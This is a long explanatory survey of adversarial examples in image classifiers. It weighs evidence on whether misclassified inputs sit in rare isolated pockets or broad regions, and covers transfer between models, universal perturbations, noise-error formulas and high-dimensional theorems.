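Fifty directions are only 1.6% of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. Computing time limited the search to fifty, and nobody knows how many more there are. The search is also greedy, fixing each direction before looking for the next and never revisiting it. A better search might find a closer boundary in the later directions, so any resulting error makes the region look narrower than it is. A more serious limitation is that the measurements, like DeepFool's, locate only the near edge of the region.

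For the adversarially trained network, some perturbations become visible from around the 20th direction, compared with beyond the 50th for the ordinary network. Paiton and colleagues show a ship that the adversarially trained network labels a car after a change of length 1.12 in the 11th direction, and say that a person might agree at first glance.

The results on MNIST are weaker. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the 500 digits. Most of the adversarial digits lay in a thin region between the decision boundary and the limits of the pixel range, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. For the ordinary network, the boundary in six-dimensional subspaces was outside the valid pixel range 90% of the time. So the region beyond the boundary may be wide even though the part that contains valid digits is thin.

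### A case for countless small regions

The best recent argument for something like pockets comes from *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023). A multi-attack is a single perturbation that changes the labels of many images at once, each to a different class of the attacker's choice. In 200 gradient steps, Fort found a perturbation that made ResNet50, an ordinary ImageNet network, give each of as many as 160 images its assigned wrong label.

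Fort uses this to estimate how many regions surround each image. Suppose there are C classes, and a perturbation that moves an image into one of these regions has a 1/C chance of producing the class the attacker wants. The chance of success on all n images is (1/C)<sup>n</sup>, so about C<sup>n</sup> regions must surround each image for a suitable perturbation to exist. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, that is 10<sup>300</sup> regions. Fort attributes the difficulty of defending networks partly to "how small a cell each high-confidence region seems to be".

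The attacks succeeded, but the estimate assumes that a perturbation produces the target labels by chance. Suppose a network has two classes, and each of 160 images has a single flat boundary nearby, with all 160 boundaries perpendicular to one another. A step straight across one image's boundary then doesn't change the other images' distances from theirs. An attacker can therefore add up the steps for any chosen images and produce any of the 2<sup>160</sup> possible sets of labels with one perturbation. Fort's formula would give about 10<sup>48</sup> regions around each image, when there are only two.

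ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions leave plenty of room for boundaries that face in different directions. The combined perturbation in this example would be √160, or about 13, times as long as a single step. Fort's perturbations were well above the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, even at the highest resolution. A multi-attack therefore shows that different images are vulnerable in different directions, which is compatible with a few broad regions around each image.

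Two experiments by Fort, neither of which depends on the formula, show that the network's classes change over short distances along some lines and slices of the input space. In the first, the network assigned a picture of an aeroplane to five different classes in turn as Fort added the same perturbation multiplied by one, two, three, four and five. In the second, Fort chose a two-dimensional slice in which the labels of 288 points formed a picture of a tortoise and the letters "AGI".

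But Fort searched for lines and slices with this property, so they may be far from typical. Fort also used this search to find the opposite, optimising a perturbation P to turn a picture of a bird into a "nematode" at every multiple from P to 60P. The label then held without a break up to about 160P. Most of those pictures are badly corrupted, as are many in the five-class experiment, so both results give little evidence about the space close to an image.

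### Whether many regions can also be broad

Even if Fort's number were right, the regions could still be wide, because a space with hundreds of dimensions can hold a huge number of wide regions. For an MNIST digit with an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the points within budget form a box that is 2ε wide in each of 784 dimensions. Cutting the box in half along every dimension makes 2<sup>784</sup> pieces, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, but each piece is still ε wide in every dimension, half the width of the whole box.

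Separate patches in a slice may also belong to one region, just as the separate discs of wood in a cut through a bush belong to branches that join at the stem. Fawzi and colleagues looked for such connections in CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. They took two images with the same label and checked whether the straight line between them stayed in that class. If it didn't, they moved its midpoint back into the class and repeated the procedure on each half.

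In one test, researchers paired ordinary photographs with adversarial examples that the network put in the same class, and looked for a path between the two images that stayed within that class. They found one for all 1,000 pairs. For example, a picture of something else, altered so that the network classified it as a puma, was connected to photographs of real pumas by a chain of images that the network also classified as pumas. They also found paths for 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, and for 1,000 pairs in which one image had started as random noise. If adversarial examples were cut off from the rest of their class, these searches should often have failed.

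A connected region can still be narrow, because the paths through it can be very thin. Fawzi and colleagues also checked only a sample of points along each path, which left the points in between untested. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes PARADE, a method that starts with examples from an ordinary attack and builds a box or other connected region around them. A verification program then proves that every point in the region is adversarial, which sampling cannot do. Each proof covers only one region around one image, so it cannot show how common regions of that size are.

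Other work has examined the shape of whole class regions. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified pictures of ships stayed within the "ship" class, and that chains of such lines linked the remaining pairs. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested whether class regions have holes. They joined four images of the same class in a loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet networks, checking the surfaces at a resolution of about half a grey level per pixel.

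They ran the same test on small CIFAR-100 networks before and after training. They could fill all 2,000 loops in the trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They had adjusted the scores of the random networks so that more than one class appeared. The attempts to fill the other 643 loops reached the computing limit, which does not prove that those loops enclose holes. The comparison gives no sign that training breaks a class into fragments.

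Swaminathan and Akgün point out that a network can be easy to fool near every image without having fragmented classes, because the boundary can pass close to an image while the regions on both sides remain large and connected. Their loops run between images that the network put in the same class without any attack, so they provide little evidence about the fine structure right next to a photograph. The evidence about that structure comes from the noise, the perpendicular directions and the random slices, and it suggests that the regions are wide in many directions, at least on colour photographs.

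## Whether different models and images share the same adversarial examples

An adversarial region can be wide and still be an accident of one network's training. If it is, other networks should rarely share it. But if networks learn the vulnerable directions from the task itself, those trained for the same task should make many of the same mistakes. A similar test compares images. If the pockets are accidental, the direction that leads from one photograph to a pocket should rarely lead to a pocket from another photograph.

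### Two halves of MNIST

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether different networks share adversarial examples. They split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. For each network, they distorted the test digits until it misclassified all of them. They tested every network on the digits distorted for the other two, then repeated the test after enlarging each distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 (root-mean-square change per pixel) without changing its direction. The table gives the share of digits that each network misclassified.

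| Source of the distortion | Size about 0.06 | Size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Made for the other network trained on the same half | 6.25% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Made for a network trained on the other half | 5.1% to 8.2% | 22% to 50% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The networks misclassified about 2% of the undistorted test digits, so at the smaller distortion size, examples from the other half added only three to six percentage points to the error rate. That increase could still fit the rare-pocket hypothesis, but the results at 0.1 are much harder to explain that way. Enlarging a distortion by two-thirds should move a digit out of a small pocket, yet each network still misclassified all the digits distorted to fool it, and the other networks misclassified many more of them than before. Noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the larger distortion alone cannot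 explain these errors.

The increase is easy to explain if adversarial examples occupy broad regions. The L-BFGS attack stops just past the attacked network's boundary. If a second network's boundary lies slightly further in the same direction, the smallest distortion that fools the first network doesn't reach it, but a larger one crosses both boundaries.

The training data also mattered. Networks of different sizes shared nearly all their enlarged adversarial examples if they were trained on the same digit images, but half or fewer if they were trained on different ones. So part of each network's weakness must come from its particular training sample, as we would expect from Tanay and Griffin's overfitting account.

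### How closely two networks must agree

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, calculated how much two models must have in common for an attack to transfer. They treated the loss as linear near the image, so a step raises it in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. An attacker who cannot see the target model has to follow the gradient of a substitute. If the two gradients are 60° apart, the cosine is 0.5, and the attacker needs a step twice as long in ℓ2 norm as in a direct attack. A random direction in MNIST's 784 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the gradient, so the step would have to be about 28 times as long. Two networks can therefore share adversarial examples even when their gradients point in quite different directions, if the step is long enough.

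Demontis and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models that classify handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the target and the substitute, the model used to craft the attacks, on separate samples. Attacks succeeded more often when the substitute's gradients were better aligned with the target's. Simple, strongly regularised models tended to make better substitutes than complex ones. An attack on a complex model can end at a local peak in the loss that would disappear if the model had been trained on a different sample. Examples found at such a peak, which is the closest thing to a pocket in their account, tend not to transfer.

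### The same wrong answer

Two models could misclassify the same image for unrelated reasons, so comparing their wrong answers is informative. Goodfellow and colleagues took MNIST examples that had fooled a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier without hidden layers. The softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong digit for 54.6% of all these examples and for 84.6% of those it also misclassified. A shallow RBF network, the least linear of the three models, chose the maxout network's wrong digit for 16.0% of all the examples and 54.3% of those it also misclassified.

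If both models picked one of the nine wrong digits at random, they would agree 11% of the time. That baseline is too low, because some digits resemble each other and a network can predict some digits more often than others. Given pure noise, for example, a maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. Even so, agreement of 84.6% is hard to explain if adversarial examples are scattered at random.

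Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained in the usual way all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so its vulnerable directions should also be similar. The researchers acknowledge that this does not explain all the shared mistakes.

They also tested the idea that each network has its own quirks, which should average out over many networks. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and combined them into an ensemble. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples aimed at all twelve networks together and 87.9% of those aimed at a single member. If the second group had exploited a quirk of that one member, the other eleven should have outvoted it. A single maxout network had misclassified 89.4% under the same attack, so averaging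 gave almost no protection. The twelve networks shared a design and a training set, however, which makes transfer between them easier than between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

### Distances between boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured sharing more directly, using their sets of perpendicular directions. Between fully connected networks, more than half of the directions transferred (24.87 per digit on average), and random combinations of them fooled the second network 89% of the time. Between convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, but random combinations still fooled the second network 63% of the time. Combinations probably transferred more often than single directions because adding several directions together brings the step closer to the gradient.

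Transfer also depended on the search method. Perturbations found with a single gradient step transferred 95% of the time, compared with 17% for those found by searching only the region where the first network is exactly linear. An attack can therefore find errors specific to one network even when most of that network's errors are shared with others.

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie. They moved MNIST digits in the adversarial direction and reached the first network's boundary after an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from that point. For an adversarially trained network, the gap was 0.63. The attack's budget of 5 was enough to overshoot either boundary on a typical digit.

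The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the direction towards the nearest digit of another class. In most comparisons, the gap between two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the boundary. The gaps were much larger for adversarial examples made for a support vector machine. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how their implementation handled ten classes.

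If vulnerable directions come from the data, an attacker might not need a model. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by shifting images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. A shift of length 4 reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The shift is large and leaves a faint trace of another digit in some images, but people can still read them. It would be a strange coincidence if this one direction, computed without any network, led into accidental pockets in all three models.

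### One perturbation for most photographs

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looked for a single perturbation that would change a network's label for most photographs. The method goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current perturbation does not change an image's label, the method finds the smallest addition that would, adds it, and brings the total back within a size limit.

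"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training photographs to compute one perturbation for each of six networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. Each perturbation changed its network's predicted labels for between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 validation photographs, none of which had been used to compute it. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 training photographs, half as many as there are classes, still changed more than 30% of the predicted labels on the validation set.

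The perturbations also transferred between networks. One computed for any of the six changed 39% to 74% of the labels that another network gave. (These figures count changed labels, including those of photographs that the network had already misclassified.)

To find out why this works, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many photographs, which points straight at the nearby boundary. A universal perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels. If the directions to the boundary were unrelated from one photograph to the next, it would have needed a length of about 20,000, roughly what random noise needs. A random perturbation of length 2,000 changed 10% of the labels. One of the same length drawn at random from the 100 dimensions that best captured the collected directions changed 38%, on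 photographs that were not used to choose those dimensions.

A hundred dimensions is a tiny fraction of the roughly 150,000 in the input space, so the boundaries near different photographs must have a lot in common. But they are not all parallel. Five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, computed with the training photographs in different orders, were nearly perpendicular to one another. This is compatible with Fort's finding that an attacker can push many images towards different classes at once.

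### Transfer between current vision models

Most of the early experiments used small networks or networks of similar design. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs. For most of the attacks, they made the examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on seven other ordinary networks, including vision transformers. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255. The table shows the share of images that each of four networks misclassified under three of the attacks.

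| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 (convolutional) | Swin (transformer) | ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Ten small FGSM steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| OPS, the best method overall | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

Taking ten steps instead of one made the attack far more successful on ResNet-50 but less successful on all seven other networks. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the source network. A single step produces fewer images that fool ResNet-50, but a larger share of them also fool other networks.

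Convolutional networks and transformers have more adversarial examples in common than the first two rows alone would suggest. OPS, which searches with many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image, produced examples that fooled each of the seven other networks on more than 90% of the photographs. Shared adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly every photograph, but the ordinary attack had failed to find them. Wang and colleagues also report that examples tend to transfer better if the loss stays high all around them, as one would expect if networks share the broad parts of their adversarial regions and differ in the narrow ones.

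Making another network give a particular wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues chose the wrong class in advance, OPS succeeded on 13.0% to 34.3% of the photographs for the seven other networks. A different method, L2T, succeeded more often, on 41.5% for ViT and up to 93.6% for the others. The agreement that Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST was on whichever wrong digit the attack happened to produce, which is an easier test.

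Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied how adversarial training affects transfer, also with a budget of 16/255. They made examples on four small networks and measured how accurately eight larger ones classified them. Ordinary target networks were 32.88% accurate on examples from ordinary networks and 26.58% accurate on examples from adversarially trained ones. The difference was much greater for adversarially trained targets, which were 48.09% and 13.16% accurate. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks learn similar robust features and therefore share a weakness.

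A budget of 16/255 is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, so these results do not show that barely visible changes transfer equally well. *SCOOTER* (2025) used human judges to test images from an attack designed for transfer, and could not establish that they were indistinguishable from real ones, even though the attack looked for the smallest budget that would work for each image.

### When models do not share their errors

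Two networks that compute exactly the same function share every adversarial input, even if they work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) start from this point in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* and compare attacks on a network's input with attacks on its inner workings. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. Pixel perturbations fooled the other networks about as often as the network they were made for, or slightly less often. Perturbations applied to a hidden layer mostly failed to transfer.

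Gupta and colleagues explain this with a pair of networks whose hidden layers hold the same information in rotated coordinates. The best perturbation for one points in an essentially random direction for the other. With 512 hidden dimensions, it would typically have only about 3.5% of its original effect, and would be as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The ten networks did share a way of mapping pixels to labels, including many of the same mistakes.

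Models can also learn different mappings from the same data. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case from MNIST 3s and 7s. A linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel pairs, both classified the original digits with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of their adversarial examples transferred between the two. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but no linear model could use that product.

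The linear model kept using the shape of the digit, while the quadratic model relied on the two pixels. Both were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear model, and a change that reversed the sign of the two pixels' product fooled the quadratic model. Neither change fooled the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

Adversarial examples therefore do not always transfer, even between two accurate and vulnerable models. But a failure to transfer is not evidence for pockets, because the linear model's boundary was still flat, with half of the input space on the wrong side of it.

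## Whether adversarial examples are rare, and how rare inputs can be easy to find

The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues was right that random noise rarely produces adversarial examples. On MNIST, tailored changes of only about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise about sixteen times as large left about half of a sample of digits correctly classified. But as Tanay and Griffin pointed out, noise would also rarely produce adversarial examples if a flat boundary ran close to every digit, so this result doesn't show that they lie in rare pockets.

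### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

In the earlier example of a flat boundary at distance D from a digit and an ℓ2 budget of 5D, a perturbation needs a cosine of at least 0.2 with the shortest route to cross the boundary. In 784 dimensions, the cosine of a random direction with that route averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√784, or about 0.036. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore 5.6 standard deviations above the average, and only about one random direction in 100 million reaches it.

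An example with coin flips gives the same result. Suppose the classifier's pixel weights all have equal magnitude, and the perturbation moves each pixel up or down by the same amount. The perturbation succeeds if at least 60% of the pixels, 471 out of 784, move in the right direction. A program that flips a coin for each pixel gets 392 right on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so it almost never reaches 471. An attacker who uses the signs of the gradient gets all 784 right, and would still succeed with 313 of them wrong.

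The successful directions form a single wide, solid cap on the sphere around the digit. If the shortest route pointed to the North Pole of a globe, the cap would cover everything north of the latitude of Djibouti, or 40% of the surface. The cap has the same angle in 784 dimensions, but nearly all of that sphere's surface lies close to the equator, outside the cap.

| Dimensions | Chance that a random direction falls in the cap |
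|---|---|
| 3 (a globe) | 40% |
| 100 | about 2% |
| 784 (MNIST) | about 1 in 100 million |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 1 in 10<sup>29</sup> |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | about 1 in 10<sup>1,337</sup> |

This same cap has room for 25 mutually perpendicular directions. Its rarity also depends heavily on the noise budget. On MNIST, about 0.25% of random directions succeed with a budget of 10D and about 16% with 28D, so calling adversarial examples rare means little without giving the size of the noise.

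### The square-root rule

The factor of 28 between a random direction and the shortest route on MNIST is the square root of 784, the number of input dimensions. In d dimensions the factor is roughly √d, so it is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this rule up to constant factors for flat boundaries and for curved ones that bend gently enough. For a single random direction, the curvature condition is severe, because the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d times its distance from the image, or more than 750,000 times for an ImageNet photograph.

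The flatness condition is easier to meet if the attacker may search a random subspace of m dimensions for the best perturbation. The factor then falls to √(d/m), a rule that later also held for attacks confined to random slices. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four networks, using subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of all the dimensions. The average distance to the boundary was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance. The fit is very close, but these tests didn't cover single random directions, where the theorem requires the most flatness.

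The network VGG-F labelled a photograph of a cauliflower "artichoke" after each of three perturbations. One was purely random and had to be plainly visible. Another, the best from a random 10-dimensional subspace, was much fainter, since the rule divides the necessary length by about √10. In a separate example, the perturbation consisted entirely of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network labelled the resulting picture "pineapple", although it looked unchanged. Perturbations built from these words could use only about one dimension in 228.

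*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the square-root rule to other kinds of noise. The extended rule covers linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, and classifiers whose boundary is roughly flat near the image. The condition on the weights is necessary for some kinds of noise. If a classifier used only one pixel, an attacker who chose the change to that pixel would have little advantage over one who picked it at random.

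### Testing the cap on a real network

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, used the cap to model real networks and explain why randomness in a defence makes attacks miss. They assume that moving in most directions from an image barely changes the network's scores, and that a path along an adversarial direction crosses the boundary exactly once within the budget. Under these assumptions, a perturbation succeeds if its component along the adversarial direction is long enough, whatever its other components are. An image may have several separate caps.

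They tested the model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they found an adversarial direction with PGD and drew 100 random directions. They then gradually rotated each random direction toward the adversarial one until the two matched, keeping the perturbation's length fixed. If the errors form a cap, the network should classify the image correctly until the direction reaches the edge of the cap, and misclassify it from there on.

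Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% over about 0.11 of a scale running from 0 (all random) to 1 (all adversarial). The drop is abrupt, but a perfect cap would make it sharper. If the boundary were exactly flat and PGD pointed straight at it, the drop would span at most 0.024, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions all have nearly the same cosine with the adversarial one. Liu and Wei see the more gradual drop as a sign that the boundary is slightly curved, and report that attacks exploit the curvature.

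Unlike the rest, a small group of images often changed labels under random changes, and accuracy on them fell more gradually, presumably because they lie very close to a boundary. Liu and Wei conclude that adversarial regions are large and continuous, rather than the scattered "small droplets" of the 2013 hypothesis. But their test follows only paths that end in a known adversarial direction, so it would not reveal small pockets elsewhere.

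### What noise errors reveal about distance

If noise causes a measurable number of errors, their frequency can be used to estimate how close the boundary is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a flat boundary at distance D. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ per pixel moves the image towards the boundary by an amount that follows a bell curve, also with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noise causes an error when this amount exceeds D, so the error rate is

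p = 1 − Φ(D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = σΦ⁻¹(1 − p).

With an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise does: it is about σ√d. In three dimensions the noise has a length of 0.17, so the nearest error is further away than a typical noisy point. On CIFAR-10 the length is 5.5, and on ImageNet it is about 39, or 167 times the distance to the nearest error. A network that classifies 99 out of 100 such noisy images correctly could therefore seem to have only distant errors.

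The distance also grows slowly as errors become rarer. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million, with the same noise, only doubles the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of σ = 0.1 and tested it with noise of the same strength. For about 40% of the test images, the network still misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies. If the boundary near those images is flat, it is at most 0.31 away from them.

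The formula fits the 2013 figures less well. For the larger of the two-layer networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, the boundary was about 1.8 away on average. Noise with σ = 0.3 would have to move an input six standard deviations in the right direction to reach it, which should happen less than once in a billion draws. But the network misclassified 4.3% of its training digits under this noise, and none without it. With σ = 1, a single boundary 1.8 away would account for errors on 3% or 4% of the digits, but the network misclassified half of them.

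Noise therefore caused errors far more often than the average distance to the boundary would suggest. Curved boundaries are not needed to explain this, because it also happened with a softmax classifier without hidden layers, whose boundaries are flat. Noise with σ = 0.3 raised its error rate on the training digits from 6.7% to 15.6%, although its boundary was about 1.7 away on average.

A likelier reason is that the distance varies from digit to digit, and the digits closest to a boundary produce most of the errors. At σ = 0.3, noise would carry a digit across a boundary 0.5 away about 5% of the time. Each digit also has up to nine other classes around it. At σ = 1, the noise has a length of 28, ten times the distance between the closest 4 and 9, so we can no longer infer much from the shape of the boundary right next to the digit.

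### How well the formula fits modern networks

Ford and colleagues avoided this averaging problem by measuring noise errors and distance on the same images. They used several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained on noisy or adversarial images. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most of the medians they plotted for groups of 50 images lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with its errors further away than predicted.

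Individual images can fit the flat-boundary formula less well. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to a photograph of a panda, the model answered "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. From that rate, the formula puts the poodle boundary 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The formula has to be applied to each wrong class separately, and if the indri boundary were flat, the model would label about 38% of the noisy images "indri".

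Ford and colleagues used noise errors to test for pockets directly. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time. For that error rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. They also averaged many of the misclassified noisy images, each about 2.8 from the original. The average was only 0.33 from the original, and the network still misclassified it.

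Averaging cancels the differences between the noisy images. If they had landed in pockets scattered in all directions, averaging would have left little more than a faint random change, which should not alter the label. But the average was misclassified, which suggests that many of the errors lay on the same side of the image, as they would beyond a flat boundary. This is good evidence for a broad region, but it comes from a single image.

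The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the argument to errors of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate p below one half, then for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) of an error. When the boundary is flat, exactly half do. Splitting the same share of errors into small pockets would generally bring them closer to a typical noisy copy.

To see how close real networks come to the limit, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the error nearest to each copy. On all five networks, the median distance was close to the limit, as expected if the errors lay beyond a nearly flat boundary. But the search used PGD, which could have missed tiny pockets of errors closer to the copies. The theorem also applies only to the noisy copies and gives no guarantee for the clean image.

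The relation between noise and distance can fail. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had used adversarial training to make an MNIST network resistant to small ℓ∞ changes, but Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate on noisy images than an ordinary network (78.2% compared with 96.9% at σ = 0.3). The network seems to have learned to round each pixel towards black or white. Rounding removes small changes to every pixel but makes the network's response far from linear, so the formula no longer applies.

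### When nearby errors are unavoidable

Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, every classifier must have errors close to most of its inputs. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point is close to any set that isn't extremely small.

An inequality that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use shows that nearly every image can be close to a member of a rare set. If a set contains a thousandth, by volume, of all possible images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a random image has a one in a thousand chance of being in it. But more than 99.9% of all images lie within an ℓ2 distance of 3 of the set, whatever its shape and however many pixels the images have. For an image of ImageNet size, a distance of 3 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about two grey levels.

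In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied artificial data spread over concentric spheres. If a classifier gets even a small share of a sphere wrong, most points on it are close to an error. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, if the error rate is 1%, at least half of all points are within 0.083 of an error. This argument doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

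Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved a result in 2018 that covers perfect classifiers too. It assumes that the classifier assigns the class in question to less than half of the space of possible images, and that the class is not too concentrated in any part of that space. Let U be the highest density of the class, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly over the whole space. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the theorem, an image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

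1 − U e<sup>−πε²</sup> / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%, but a class with U = 1 would consist of static. For images the size of ImageNet's, a distance of 1 is less than one grey level per pixel value, so almost every image in such a class would have an adversarial example that nobody could see.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real photographs come close to meeting this condition. For each class, they turned the axes to follow the main directions in which the images vary, then enclosed all the images in the smallest box they could fit. They expressed the volume of the box as e<sup>−λn</sup>, where n is the number of pixel values. If the class fits inside the box, U must be at least e<sup>λn</sup>.

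For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the larger size, U would have about 35,000 digits, and the theorem guarantees an adversarial example only if the attacker may change the pixel values by 0.96 on average (root mean square), which is nearly the whole range from black to white. Even at the smaller size, the attacker would need a change of 0.50, enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey. Actual attacks in the same study typically needed changes between 0.001 and 0.01.

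The boxes are probably too small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had too few photographs to fill them, so they made 36 to 100 altered copies of each, and such copies resemble one another more than new photographs would. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller before the theorem could guarantee the adversarial examples that the attacks found, so photographs clearly don't meet the condition in any useful sense.

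This does not show that adversarial examples are avoidable. A theorem by Pal and colleagues, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also discuss, shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to a very small part of the space. This condition is not sufficient by itself, but it is if the classes are also far enough apart, which is generally infeasible to check for real photographs. The theorems explain how errors can be both rare and close to nearly every input, but they don't establish that this is why real networks have them.

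Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended Shafahi's theorem to attacks that must produce a chosen wrong label. One class's region is smaller than that of all the wrong classes together, so a random image is less likely to land in it. But if every class has at least a fixed share of the space, the extra distance needed to reach the chosen class does not grow with the number of pixels. Although the proof depends on the same unrealistic condition about density, the experiments agree with its prediction, since the extra distortion needed to produce a chosen label shrank as the images got larger.

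### Confident labels for meaningless inputs

People sometimes argue that adversarial examples are not rare, because networks confidently label random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% in its errors. A softmax classifier without hidden layers made it on 59.8%. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 made the same kind of mistake on 93.4% of 1,000 noise samples.

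The linear explanation accounts for this well. A linear classifier's score tends to become more extreme as the input moves away from the data, so an input far from every digit often gets a very confident label. The choice of label is fairly arbitrary. The CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its errors as frogs and none as horses, whereas the classifier in Goodfellow's later example for KDnuggets labelled most of the noise as horses.

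But like those "horses", the samples are far from real images. A sample of the noise used on MNIST is typically at an ℓ2 distance of at least 28 from any digit, about 15 times as far as the adversarial examples of 2013. It also has no correct label, so the network is wrong to give any label high confidence.

The shallow RBF network gave none of the noise samples a confident label, but FGSM still fooled it on more than half of the test digits. The share of noise samples that get a confident label is therefore a poor guide to how many errors lie close to real images.

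Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network until it no longer gave a confident label to any of the random noise. A single gradient step from a noise sample could still produce a meaningless input that the network labelled with confidence, so such inputs were easy to find with a gradient even though random sampling no longer found them.

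## What the change of view did to training, defences and judgements of risk

Tabacof and Valle remarked that isolated adversarial images would be less worrying than large regions of them. This makes sense if the attacker can't fully control the image that reaches the model. A website may compress an uploaded picture, and a camera adds noise. Small random changes would soon move an image out of a tiny pocket, but in a space with so many dimensions they seldom carry it back across a flat boundary. Changes other than random noise, such as blurring or a different camera angle, may undo an attack even in a large region.

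Broad regions of error are worse than isolated pockets for a network already in use, but training can correct them in a more general way. If each image had only a handful of isolated pockets nearby, a defender might be able to find and correct them one by one for the training images, but this would reveal nothing about the pockets near new images. In a broad region, correcting a single point is useless if its neighbours stay wrong. Moving the boundary outwards, however, removes a whole range of errors at once, and because different images share many vulnerable directions, the improvement can carry over to images the network has never seen.

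### Training on adversarial examples

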